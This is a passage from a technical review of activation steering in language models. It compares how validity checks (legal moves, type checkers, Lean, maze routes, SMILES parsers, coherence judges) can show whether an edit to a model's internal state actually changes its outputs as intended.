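Other methods correct the activation directly or change the path of the edit. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use, on natural activations. It treats an edited activation as partly noisy and removes the noise, which should keep the intended change while making the text more fluent. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to the activations for questions such as "What is four days after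 Monday?" and edits along that surface instead of in a straight line. This makes the outputs more like the model's unedited ones. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that straight-line edits moved a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while edits along a fitted curve kept them much closer.

These results concern output quality, which is what most users of steering care about, but they are weaker evidence about the route. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that output becomes less valid as an edit moves further from natural activations. That may be a good rule for fluency, but Liu and Chen's wrong-route successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Grant and colleagues also warn that hidden pathways may still be active after divergence is reduced. Distance at the edit is an even less reliable guide if later layers pull unusual activations back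 towards natural ones, as *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports.

Applying the penalty after the edit, to the later feed-forward activations, addresses the route more directly. When Liu and Chen did this on GPT-2's he/she task, the share of successes that relied mainly on silent, hijacked or distributed pathways fell from 98.5–100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty can steer the search towards the normal route only if that route is available. When they excluded the genuine directions from the search, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted units.

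### What a rules check adds

Liu and Chen's tasks have two possible answers, so a hidden pathway only has to push one difference in the right direction. A rules check can require much more. In the five-disc Othello example, the edited model should drop F5, keep D3 and F3, and add C3 and E2. A faulty edit that happened to get the first three right would still have to add the one correct pair out of the 1,540 possible pairs from the other 56 empty tiles. Matching the whole set of legal moves by accident is therefore much less likely than flipping one of two answers.

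This is an argument rather than an experimental result. No study appears to have planted hidden pathways, or used clamping to look for them, in an Othello or chess model. The argument applies mainly to tests that check the full set of moves, or at least the newly legal ones, and much less to a high legal move rate.

Even if an edited model's outputs match the legal moves exactly, the match does not show how the model reached them. The rules might be implemented in later layers, by neurons that detect patterns of discs. An edit could activate the right neurons through a direction that the model never uses in natural games, and the outputs would still match. The check would show that those neurons follow the rules, but not that they normally get their information from the edited direction.

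Late Othello positions are the closest practical example of this gap. The model may partly rely on a shortcut there, yet Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's edits to its board representation still worked. The edits show that this representation can determine the model's moves late in the game, but not how much the unedited model depends on it.

Clamping could provide more direct evidence. A researcher could collect real games in which E2 is a legal move, record the natural range of each later neuron, and then edit the disc on E5 while clamping those neurons to their recorded ranges. The games would need to share only the legal move, not the board, so the test would work even for boards that no game reaches. If clamping removed E2's probability after the edit but not in real games left out of the recording, the edit probably relied on unnatural activity. If E2 kept its probability in both cases, the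 edit could still have relied on an unusual combination of normal values.

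## Code, proofs, mazes and molecules: domains with a program that checks validity

The chess experiments depend on a known state, a program that lists the valid outputs for that state, and a way to list them again after the edit. Other domains meet these requirements to varying degrees.

| Domain | The state | What a program can check | Valid outputs after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | the board | it lists every legal move | change the board and list the moves again |
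| Code | the types or values of the variables at one line | a type checker or a test run accepts or rejects an output | change the variable and check again |
| Formal proofs | the known facts and the goals still to prove | a proof checker accepts or rejects each step | change a fact or a goal and check again |
| Mazes | the open passages, the start and the target | a search program lists the routes | open or close a passage and search again |
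| JSON and similar formats | the facts that the output should report | a parser checks the form only | the form rules stay the same, and the facts need a separate record |
| Molecules | often only a request; in synthesis planning, the product to make | a parser and simple chemical rules check that the molecule is possible | the rules stay the same, but the product can change |
| Proteins | often only a requested property | every string of amino acids is well formed, and other models estimate how it folds | there is no valid set to recompute |

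Type checkers and proof checkers can't list every valid output, because there are infinitely many. Researchers can still measure how often an edited model's outputs are valid, but unlike in the Othello studies, they can't count the valid outputs that the model wrongly rules out. As a partial substitute, they can test the model on a fixed list of outputs, chosen so that some are valid only before the edit and others only after it.

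It is easier to see how the unedited model behaves in the target state with code than with chess. A researcher often only has to change a word in the prompt, whereas in chess she needs a game record that leads to the target board.

### A variable that changes from a number to text

Suppose a model has to complete the last line of this Python function:

```
def label(count: int) -> str:
    return
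```

The annotation `int` means `count` is a whole number, and `-> str` means the function must return text. An edit to the activations is meant to make the model treat `count` as text. The prompt still contains `count: int`, but the target state is the same function with `count: str`. Python can't add a number to text, so changing the type of `count` changes which completions are valid.

| Completion | Parser | Type checker, original program | Type checker, altered program |
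|---|---|---|---|
| `"Total: " + str(count)` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `"Total: " + str(count + 1)` | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| `"Total: " + count` | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| `count / 2` | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `"Total: " + str(count` | rejects | – | – |

A parser checks only whether the text has the structure of a Python program, so its result doesn't depend on the type of `count`. It accepts `"Total: " + str(count + 1)`, but the type checker rejects this line in the altered program, where `count` is text and can't be added to a number. If the edited model writes this line, the edit has had too little effect. The completion `"Total: " + count` is valid only if `count` is text, just as the bishop move f1c4 is valid only with the e2 pawn deleted.

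If an earlier line contains `count // 2`, the altered program fails the type check whatever the model writes, which makes failures hard to interpret. The researcher can first check the altered program with a harmless completion, such as `"Total"`, and then count only additional errors. She also needs completions that use the variable, because `"Total"` is valid in both programs.

### Steering models that write code

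Published experiments on code mostly try to improve the model's answer to an unchanged program. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) studied models that fill in a missing type annotation in Python or TypeScript. They took programs that a model annotated correctly and changed them in ways that don't affect what the program does, such as renaming a variable, until the model got the type wrong. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the answer from the correct `dict` to `Repository`.

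Their steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations on original and changed programs, taken just before the missing type and computed from hundreds of programs. They tested it on five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each test set contained 100 tasks that the model got wrong, so accuracy without steering was zero. On TypeScript, adding the vector to five consecutive layers corrected 50–60% of answers when the programs contained all kinds of change, and up to 80% when only types were renamed. Random vectors did much worse. Vectors from Python programs worked almost as well on TypeScript, and vice versa.

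Lucchetti and Guha scored each answer against the known type in the unchanged program, so they measured validity against the original state. Renaming a variable doesn't change its type, so the edit was supposed to restore a state the program already had. The experiment is good evidence that the models had usable information about types, but it can't show whether a model would follow an edited type that contradicts the program's text.

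Requiring an exact match is also stricter than requiring validity, since a vague type such as `any` often passes a type checker. Lucchetti and Guha ran the checker on the wrong answers before steering and found that steering helped less where more of those answers already passed (a correlation of −0.69 over 70 combinations of model, language and kind of change). They report only exact matches after steering. If, for example, 60% of the wrong answers passed before steering and 55% of the steered answers were exact matches, the share of valid answers could have risen or fallen.

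**Running whole programs.** Test cases check more than types. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, to compare steering by a fixed vector or rotation with the paper's own method. That method monitors a few parts of the attention step and corrects them only when their outputs move too far in directions typical of wrong solutions.

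| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| Fixed vector | 57.3% | 46.3% |
| Fixed rotation | 59.1% | 51.8% |
| Correction only when needed | 60.4% | 60.4% |

Gemma solved about 16 fewer problems with the fixed vector than without edits, and about seven more with the selective method. The gain of seven is well within the confidence intervals that Li, Guruprasad and colleagues report. They suggest that fixed steering disrupts the syntax of the code. That is possible, but failed tests don't distinguish syntax errors from wrong algorithms. Running a parser on the failed programs would. The problems stayed the same, so this is again a test against the original state.

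Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on 500,000 short programs for a robot called Karel, which moves around a grid and handles markers. Each program came after five pairs of grids that showed the world before and after it ran. The training text never showed the world at the steps in between, yet probes of the model's internal state could partly read the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it.

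The probe might have learned to infer these from a stored list of commands. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the commands, for example by swapping left and right turns, and trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the new meanings. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done equally well. Instead, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 57.3% with swapped turns, and to 53.1% with a more thorough reassignment. This modest drop suggests that the activations reflect the commands' original meanings.

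Although this is called an intervention, it involved no edits to activations, so it doesn't test whether the output follows an edited state. Karel would suit such a test well. A researcher could edit the robot's direction halfway through a program and run the remaining commands from the altered state. Karel has five commands, so there are only 125 possible three-command endings, and a computer could check them all. The five example worlds complicate the edit a little, because the robot has a different position and direction in each.

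### Proof steps in Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof checker for mathematics. At each point in a proof, it records the known facts and the goals still to prove. A user or model supplies a step called a tactic, which closes a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. *ProofBridge* (2025) describes an interface that applies tactics one at a time, so a researcher can inspect the state after each step. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that Lean checks that every tactic is sound, but that a proof is complete only if the tactics together close all the goals.

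This setting allows a clean test of a state edit. Suppose h is the fact that a = b, the goal is to prove b = a, and an edit makes the model treat h as b = a.

| Step | With h: a = b | With h: b = a |
|---|---|---|
| `exact h.symm` (turn h round and use it) | accepted | rejected |
| `exact h` (use h as it stands) | rejected | accepted |
| `rw [h]` (substitute one letter for the other) | accepted | accepted |

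All three steps are well formed. Only `exact h` would show that the model had followed the edited fact. Deleting h would be a worse test because the goal would then have no proof, so even a perfect edit would score zero on complete proofs.

Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, steered models that write Lean proofs, without changing the theorems. They used about 7,400 pairs of prompts, one with an explanation in ordinary language and one without, and took the difference in average activations as their steering vector. The vector was meant to make the models reason informally before each step. They tested it on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems.

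| Model | Proved without steering | Proved with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| InternLM2 7B | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 48.2% | 66.4% |

On a much harder set of 657 university problems, the strongest model proved seven instead of six.

The large gain for StepProver is uncertain. Kirtania and Iyer report totals of 117 theorems without steering and 162 with it, but their breakdown by proof length adds up to 128 without steering. The difference of 11 equals the number of proofs with more than 30 steps, so the total of 117 may leave those proofs out. In that case the gain would be 34 theorems instead of 45.

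Lean checked every proof against the original theorem, so the successful proofs are valid. The pass rate is a much weaker measure of how often the model writes valid steps, because the search tries many candidates for each theorem and discards those that Lean rejects. A steered model could therefore make more mistakes and still prove more theorems if its candidates were more varied. Kirtania and Iyer report that steering led to more failures as well as more proofs. Measuring the effect on validity would require comparing the share of proposed tactics that Lean accepts with and without the edit.

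### Opening and closing passages in a maze

Mazes are the closest match to the board edits. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained small models on written descriptions of mazes. Each prompt lists the open passages between neighbouring cells in random order, each followed by a semicolon, then gives the start and target. The model writes the route cell by cell. The two models chosen for study, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

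The first layer gathers information about the two cells of each passage at the semicolon that follows them. Spies and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations after this layer and used decision trees to find the features that mark each passage. They opened a passage by setting its feature to the highest value seen in a sample of mazes, and closed one by setting its feature to zero. They made the change at every semicolon and tried it on 200 mazes for each passage. They then measured validity against the target state by comparing the model's route with the correct route in the altered maze.

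Opening a maze passage is a stricter test than closing one. Suppose four cells in a square, A, B, C and D, are joined by passages A–B, B–C and C–D, so the only route from A to D is through B and C. If an edit opens A–D, the old route is still legal but no longer the shortest. Going straight from A to D, which was illegal before, shows that the model has followed the edit. If instead all four passages start open and an edit closes A–D, the correct route through B and C was already legal. A model could then pass just by avoiding A–D, as a chess model could by no longer moving a deleted pawn.

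Spies and colleagues found that edits worked better at opening passages than at closing them, which is encouraging because opening is the harder test. They suggest that the models rely more on signs that a passage exists than on the absence of such signs. The prompt may also contribute, because it still lists the two cells of a closed passage, where later layers can read them again, but contains nothing that contradicts an opened one.

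In Stan, opening a passage worked in 35% of cases, while closing one always failed. The training mazes had no loops, so closing a passage on the route would have cut the start off from the target. To leave another route, the test added an extra passage to the prompt, but Stan can't solve mazes with prompts longer than those it saw in training. Its failures therefore can't be used to judge the edit, and the evidence that closing is harder comes only from Terry.

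Stan could sometimes use an extra passage when the researchers added it through the activations, but failed when they wrote the same passage into the prompt. In such cases, an unedited model that reads the altered text is a poor guide to what a successful edit should achieve.

Editing SAE features worked in the maze models, where Spies and colleagues say earlier attempts with linear probes had limited success. In the chess experiments of Davis and colleagues, editing SAE features had almost no effect. The layout of the prompt may explain the difference between mazes and chess. In the maze prompts, the activation at a semicolon has to represent only the maze passage listed just before it, and one or two features are enough for that. In chess, a single activation has to represent up to 32 pieces. The maze SAEs also seem to lose little that affects behaviour, since replacing the models' activations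 with unedited SAE reconstructions didn't change what the models did.

### Output format and length

Sometimes a researcher only wants to change the form of the output. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, steered four general-purpose models towards formats such as JSON, a notation for structured data, or text entirely in lowercase. The direction u for each format is a difference of averages between requests with a formatting instruction and the same requests without it. The edit is

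x′ = x + (z̄ − x·u)u

where u has length 1 and z̄ is the average of x·u on requests that include the instruction. After the edit, the activation's component along u always equals this average. Karvonen tried the same idea in chess, and there it did slightly worse than a fixed strength.

On 163 requests that didn't state the format requirement, the models met it about 10% of the time before steering and about 30% after. The 10% met it by chance, for example because an answer happened to contain no commas. When the prompt included the instruction, the models already complied 60–90% of the time, and steering significantly improved on that in two of the four models. Steering for brevity also made the models stay within a limit of one to five sentences more often.

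Stolfo and colleagues tried to keep a model from using a certain word by adding a vector built from prompts that prohibited the word. This made the word more likely, apparently because the vector represented the word more strongly than the prohibition. Subtracting the vector for *including* the word worked.

In the format experiments, a script scored only the form of the outputs. That is the right measure for this kind of behaviour steering, but it leaves out almost everything else. For example, a page of repeated lowercase letters passes the lowercase test. Stolfo and colleagues saw a few steered outputs with nonsensical or repeated text, so they also had another language model rate the quality of the answers.

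### Molecules

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Ethanol, for example, is `CCO`. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) separates two kinds of error. Text with a syntactic error, such as the missing bracket in `C(C`, doesn't describe any structure. Text with a semantic error describes a structure that breaks basic chemical rules, as in `C(C)(C)(C)(C)C`, where one carbon atom has five bonds.

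Li, Guruprasad and colleagues steered GPT-OSS 20B, a general-purpose language model, to write valid molecules that bind strongly to a chosen protein. They generated 500 molecules per method and estimated binding with a docking program, where lower scores indicate stronger binding.

| Method | Valid SMILES | Docking score (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.4% | −7.36 |
| Fixed rotation | 51.4% | −7.44 |
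| Fixed vector | 57.8% | −7.20 |
| Correction only when needed | 54.8% | −7.54 |
| The same, with separate corrections for validity and binding | 54.8% | −7.56 |

With 500 molecules, sampling error can easily produce a four-percentage-point difference between two methods, so only the fixed vector clearly improved validity. But it gave the worst docking score. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues think it pushed the model towards common, generic molecules that are easy to write correctly.

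Their validity score measures only form, as the share of outputs that a parser can read. The rules for writing a molecule are the same whatever the model represents, so the standard for validity doesn't depend on the edited state. Steering isn't needed to produce well-formed outputs. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* repairs invalid SMILES by converting them into SELFIES, a notation whose design rules out invalid molecules, and back again. This makes every output valid, but a repaired molecule may not match the request.

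In synthesis planning, a model receives a product, which is closer to a state, and proposes ingredients for making it. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (2026) first discards outputs that aren't valid SMILES, then uses a second model to predict what the proposed ingredients would produce and compares this with the requested product. The study guides generation with a classifier and doesn't test a state edit, but the same check could be used to test one. If an edit made the model treat the product as a different molecule, the prediction should match that molecule and not the product in the prompt. This check is less reliable than a chess program because the predicting model can be wrong.

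### Proteins

Proteins are the extreme case because every string of the 20 amino-acid letters is well formed, so even random strings would all pass a check of form. Researchers instead use predictors, which are trained models and can be wrong.

The usual edit is a difference of averages. *Steering Protein Language Models* (2025) motivates it by showing that activations for proteins with and without a property form partly separate clusters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, examined what happens as this edit gets stronger. They steered ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters, towards proteins that dissolve easily:

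x′ = (x + αv) · ‖x‖ ÷ ‖x + αv‖

The scaling keeps the length of the activation the same. As α increased, the predicted solubility rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but the confidence of ESMFold, a program that predicts how a protein folds, fell from 0.66 to 0.32. In one example, the steered model produced a chain made only of the amino acid glycine. Its predicted solubility was 0.99, while ESMFold's confidence was 0.35. The chain would have counted as an excellent result if judged only by solubility, the property the edit was meant to improve.

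Zhang and colleagues found a sign of this failure in the activations. For each position in a sequence, they compute

Σ ((h_d − μ_d) ÷ σ_d)², summed over all 1,280 numbers in the activation

and then average over positions. Here μ_d and σ_d are the mean and standard deviation of each number on natural proteins. The score fell from 1,226 without steering to 642 with strong steering, close to the 604 of random amino acids. The activations for the damaged sequences were therefore unusually *near* the average. A detector that flags only activations far from the average would miss them, which is a further reason not to rely on distance alone.

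They use the score to filter finished sequences. At one steering strength, keeping only sequences that scored at least 1,229 raised ESMFold's average confidence from 0.40 to 0.65 and also raised predicted solubility. The filter kept 16% of 128 sequences, or about 20. It is quite strict, since the average unsteered sequence scored 1,226 and would fail. Filtering selects promising candidates from a damaged batch but doesn't make the edit less damaging.

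*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) tries to correct the activations during steering and judges the results by predicted structure. It steers properties that a formula can compute from the sequence, such as how strongly a protein repels water. These scores don't depend on a trained predictor, which could be wrong, but a nonsensical sequence can still score well. For example, a chain made only of isoleucine gets the highest possible score for repelling water.

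These measurements test whether a sequence has the desired property and looks likely to fold, but only laboratory work could confirm either. None of them compares an original state with a target state.

### Decoding restricted to a grammar

A program can also enforce form while the model writes. At each step, it removes every token that can't continue a well-formed output and rescales the rest:

p′(v) = p(v) ÷ Σ p(u), summed over all allowed tokens u

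If the model finishes its output, the output is certain to be well formed, but it may be incorrect. Jin and Rinard restricted their model to Karel commands, so every output was a well-formed program throughout training. For the first half of training, about 10% of the programs did what the example grids required. At one point, the model responded to every task with a program that repeated the command to pick up a marker nine times. By the end, 92.4% of the programs were correct.

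Checking that an output is valid also doesn't show whether an edit worked. Suppose a prompt says that a customer has paid, and an edit is meant to make the model treat the bill as unpaid. The model then fills in a JSON record. A JSON grammar allows both `{"paid": true}` and `{"paid": false}`, and so does a stricter rule that the value must be true or false. A test of the edit has to compare the output with the edited fact.

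Restricted decoding also hides damage from an edit, as a mask over illegal moves does in chess, so a researcher should record how much probability the restriction removes at each step, with and without the edit.

Stricter restrictions can enforce type rules as well as syntax, but type rules depend on the state. In the earlier example, a restriction based on `count: int` would block `"Total: " + count`, the completion that shows the edit worked. A restriction based on `count: str` would make every completion valid for the altered program, even without an edit to the model. To test a state edit, a researcher should therefore restrict decoding only by rules that are the same in both states, such as Python's syntax, and run the type checker on the finished output.

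## Ordinary text, where no program can check the rules

No program can list the sentences that may come next in a story. Suppose a story begins "Nadia lent her only umbrella to her brother and walked to the station", and a researcher edits the activations to make the model represent that Nadia kept the umbrella. The original state is the story as written, and the target state is the same story except that Nadia still has her umbrella.

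| Continuation | Original story | Target story |
|---|---|---|
| When it began to rain, she opened the umbrella. | contradicts it | fits |
| When it began to rain, she regretted lending the umbrella. | fits | contradicts it |
| When it began to rain, she ran for the nearest doorway. | fits | odd but possible |
| She bought a newspaper at the kiosk. | fits | fits |

The third continuation has no counterpart in chess. Nadia might run for a doorway because the wind is too strong for an umbrella, or because she has forgotten she has one. Even the first continuation would fit the original story if her brother had caught up with her and given the umbrella back. Readers judge how well a sentence fits, and two careful readers can disagree.

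### Four partial checks

Researchers use several measures in place of legality. One is fluency, usually computed as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens in the output, and the probabilities come from the unedited model. Perplexity is low when that model assigns high probabilities to the tokens. A loop can therefore score well, because another "sailors" is likely after "sailors sailors sailors". Perplexity also favours a failed state edit. The brother still holds the umbrella in the prompt, so "she regretted lending the umbrella" will probably have lower perplexity than "she opened the umbrella".

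A second measure is a coherence rating from another language model, which can catch loops and broken sentences. But "she regretted lending the umbrella" is coherent English that contradicts the edited fact. A judge model given only this sentence can't detect the contradiction, and one that is also given the original opening of the story will rate the sentence above one that shows the edit worked. Like the chess program, the judge has to work from the target state, so it should read the continuation after an altered opening in which Nadia keeps her umbrella.

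Researchers also check whether the edited model keeps its scores on standard benchmarks. This can reveal a general loss of knowledge or skill, but it doesn't test whether the model writes consistently about Nadia.

The closest substitute for a list of legal moves is to ask the model about things that follow from the edited fact, such as whether Nadia gets wet. This can miss consequences nobody thought to test, and a model can answer a short question correctly and still write incoherent paragraphs.

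### Stronger edits and less coherent text

When a researcher steers a model's behaviour without changing the facts, the test is whether the output stays coherent, just as the test in chess is whether a move is legal on the original board. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured how coherence changes with the strength of the edit. They steered two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards or away from six traits, including malice, flattery and humour, by adding a difference of averages to the residual stream. GPT-4.1-mini rated 200 answers per trait on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the results of five runs.

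This study measured coherence as an outcome rather than using it to choose settings. Strong enough edits reduced coherence whether they amplified or suppressed a trait, but amplification reduced it at lower strengths and more steeply. Izawa and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the edited behaviour is from what the model normally writes. Suppressing a trait mostly leads to neutral answers, which are common, while amplifying one leads to extreme answers, which are rare. The rating method may explain part of the effect for fabrication. The judge's criteria include the absence of made-up statements, so an edit that makes a model fabricate things has to lower its coherence score.

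The collapse mostly did not show up in the usual benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except fabrication, even at edit strengths where the written answers were already incoherent. In Qwen, perplexity worsened by similar amounts for edits in both directions, although coherence did not. In Llama, perplexity tracked coherence more closely. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at weaker edits.

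A multiple-choice question may be too short to show the damage from an edit. When a model writes freely, its output becomes part of its input, so one bad sentence makes another more likely. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, measured this effect in a model that continues a story from its own text. A judge rated 82% of the model's next passages clean after ten clean passages, and 28% after ten degenerate ones.

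Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention step) that contribute most to these traits. Editing only those heads produced the traits with much less damage to coherence. So some of the damage comes from editing the whole residual stream, which also contains information unrelated to the trait.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 vectors for writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhyming structure, on versions of the same two models. For each vector, they tried two layers and a range of strengths. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, they kept the one that produced the strongest style. Other researchers who use this rating generally set the minimum at 50.

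A setting can meet the required average of 75 even if an answer fails completely. The search used five questions per setting, so four answers rated 95 and one rated 0 would average 76 and pass. Coherence is high at the chosen settings partly because the search selected for it, as with the legality of Karvonen's skill edits.

Subbiah and colleagues also report that some vectors, even at their best settings, gave incoherent text or hardly any of the intended style. Incoherence was more common in Qwen, while missing style was more common in Llama. Both coherence and style got worse as they applied more vectors at once, up to four.

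Wei and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B for an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. Their steering vector separates the model's activations on calm passages from those on stormy ones. They tested it at eight strengths in each of the model's 28 layers, from 5% to 50% of that layer's average activation length, and generated 20 continuations for each of the 224 settings.

A probe measured how calm or stormy each continuation was, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its coherence from 1 to 5. Conrad's own passages averaged 4.91. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, where coherence was lower. After measuring coherence as an outcome, Wei and colleagues used it to select settings, discarding any that averaged 2.5 or less. The eight settings they kept averaged 3.5. On their scale, 3 means mostly readable but uneven text, so their condition is far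 looser than a legality check.

In long runs, another judge classed 50% of passages as degenerate even without steering, compared with 65% when each target had a fixed steering setting and 58% when a probe picked the best of several steered candidates. The edits therefore don't account for all of the degenerate text.

A coherence rating can miss one type of degenerate text, fluent prose that doesn't belong in the world of the story. The prompt requires every scene to take place aboard the ship *Nan-Shan* or on the open sea, and it forbids new named characters. But in one passage, two new characters, Kael and Lyra, exchange a glance while "the twin moons dipped below the horizon". The coherence judge's instructions cover the flow and style of a single passage, so this one could easily receive a high rating.

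A program can check part of this rule by extracting names. With the full prompt, invented characters made up 4.2% of character mentions in steered runs, compared with 72.5% when the prompt omitted the character list and the other restrictions. This check would miss a familiar character who appears in the wrong place or speaks after dying.

Some of this drift also raised the steering score, because the probe sometimes classified passages as calm weather when they had left the story. When Wei and colleagues rejected degenerate candidates, the rank correlation between the probe's readings and the intended course of the storm fell from 0.96 to 0.79. Part of the apparent control had therefore come from text that broke the rules of the task.

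These averages can also hide large differences between prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering which works on average can have no effect or the opposite effect on individual examples. He studied 36 sets of questions with two possible answers, which are good for measuring this variation but can't show whether free text becomes incoherent.

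### Changing one fact and checking what follows

The text experiments most similar to the chess design change a fact or concept that the model represents, then check an output that depends on it. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, did this for descriptions of beakers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, swapped one US state for another in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes larger sets of swaps in later Claude models.

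| Edit | Consequences checked per edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty a second beaker | one, the next instruction | 58% valid for BART, 75% for T5 |
| Texas to California | one, the state's capital | correct |
| An unspoken concept, in 50 prompts | one | 54–70% correct, depending on the model |
| France to China, and 47 similar swaps | four | 76 of 192 answers correct |
| Spanish to French, in eight passages | six in the example shown | four changed, two did not |

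Li, Nye and Andreas used BART and T5, which encode a text with one network and write the continuation with another. Each text lists the contents of several beakers and has two versions, one ending with an instruction that empties the first beaker and the other with an instruction that empties the second. The researchers encoded both versions. In the activations from the version that empties the first beaker, they replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the other version. The combined activations should represent both beakers as empty, a situation neither version describes.

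A program can check the next instruction because the researchers generated the texts from a simulated world. An instruction to drain, pour from or mix an empty beaker is invalid.

| Activations | Valid with both beakers empty (BART, T5) | Valid with the first beaker empty (BART, T5) |
|---|---|---|
| First version, no edit | 20.4%, 37.9% | 96.2%, 93.0% |
| Edited | 57.7%, 75.4% | 86.7%, 86.8% |

The edit recovers 49% of the drop in validity for BART and 68% for T5, by the same calculation that gave 81–87% for the chess deletions. It should not affect the first beaker, which is empty before and after the edit, but the share of instructions consistent with this falls by about 10 percentage points in BART and 6 in T5. This may be because the transplanted activations come from a text in which the first beaker is still full.

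Emptying a beaker is a lenient test, like closing a maze passage, because it makes no new instructions valid. Filling an empty beaker would be a stricter test.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of features that represent Texas and activated California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is correct only if the state is California.

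Swapping in places other than US states also worked, but some of these swaps needed a stronger edit. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as selected successes, and their method of tracing features gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Another of their experiments shows that an edit to a text model can achieve its aim but break the rules of the task. The model often represents the last word of a line of verse before it starts writing the line. The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. But the prompt asks for a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "light", the unedited model ended with "night", while the edited one ended with "green". None of the edited lines printed as examples rhymes. The choice of word caused this, since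 injecting "bright" would have kept the rhyme. The success rate counts only whether the line ends with the injected word, so it doesn't measure whether the couplet rhymes.

**Swapping two concepts.** The researchers behind *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* use a method that needs no matching prompt. For each token in the vocabulary, they estimate how a small change to an activation affects the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives one direction per token at each layer. To swap "spider" and "ant", they put the two directions into a matrix V and compute

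c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where h is the activation and V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two numbers in c state how much of each direction the activation contains, and σ exchanges them. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edited one contains 1 and 5, and the rest of it stays the same.

After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the swap made the new correct answer the most likely one in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

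The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests the model uses the animal to work out the number of legs.

A further test checked whether the same swap changed the answers to several different questions. The researchers replaced the concept of France with China inside the model as it answered questions about France, such as its capital, language and continent. They did the same for months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. Of 192 answers, 76 were correct for the new concept. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and tended to fail when the original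 concept was only weakly present along its direction before the edit.

These totals don't show how often a swap produced consistent answers. The 192 answers come from 48 swaps with four questions each, so at most 19 swaps can have had all four answers right, or 25 at double strength, and the true numbers could be much lower. If the model gives Beijing as the capital but still gives French as the language, it has followed the edit on only one of the two questions, and no country fits both answers.

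### Text that does not depend on the edited concept

A swap can also change a model's answers about a text without changing how the model continues it. In one example, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped Spanish for French at the tokens of the question that followed. The model then named French as the language, Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, "Bonjour" as its word for hello and the franc as the old currency. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage. Results were similar across eight passages.

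The edited model's Spanish continuation is correct for the original state, but its answer "French" is correct only for the target state. No single language is consistent with all of its outputs, so the edit fails the global consistency test described earlier for board games. A judge checking each output separately for coherence would find nothing wrong.

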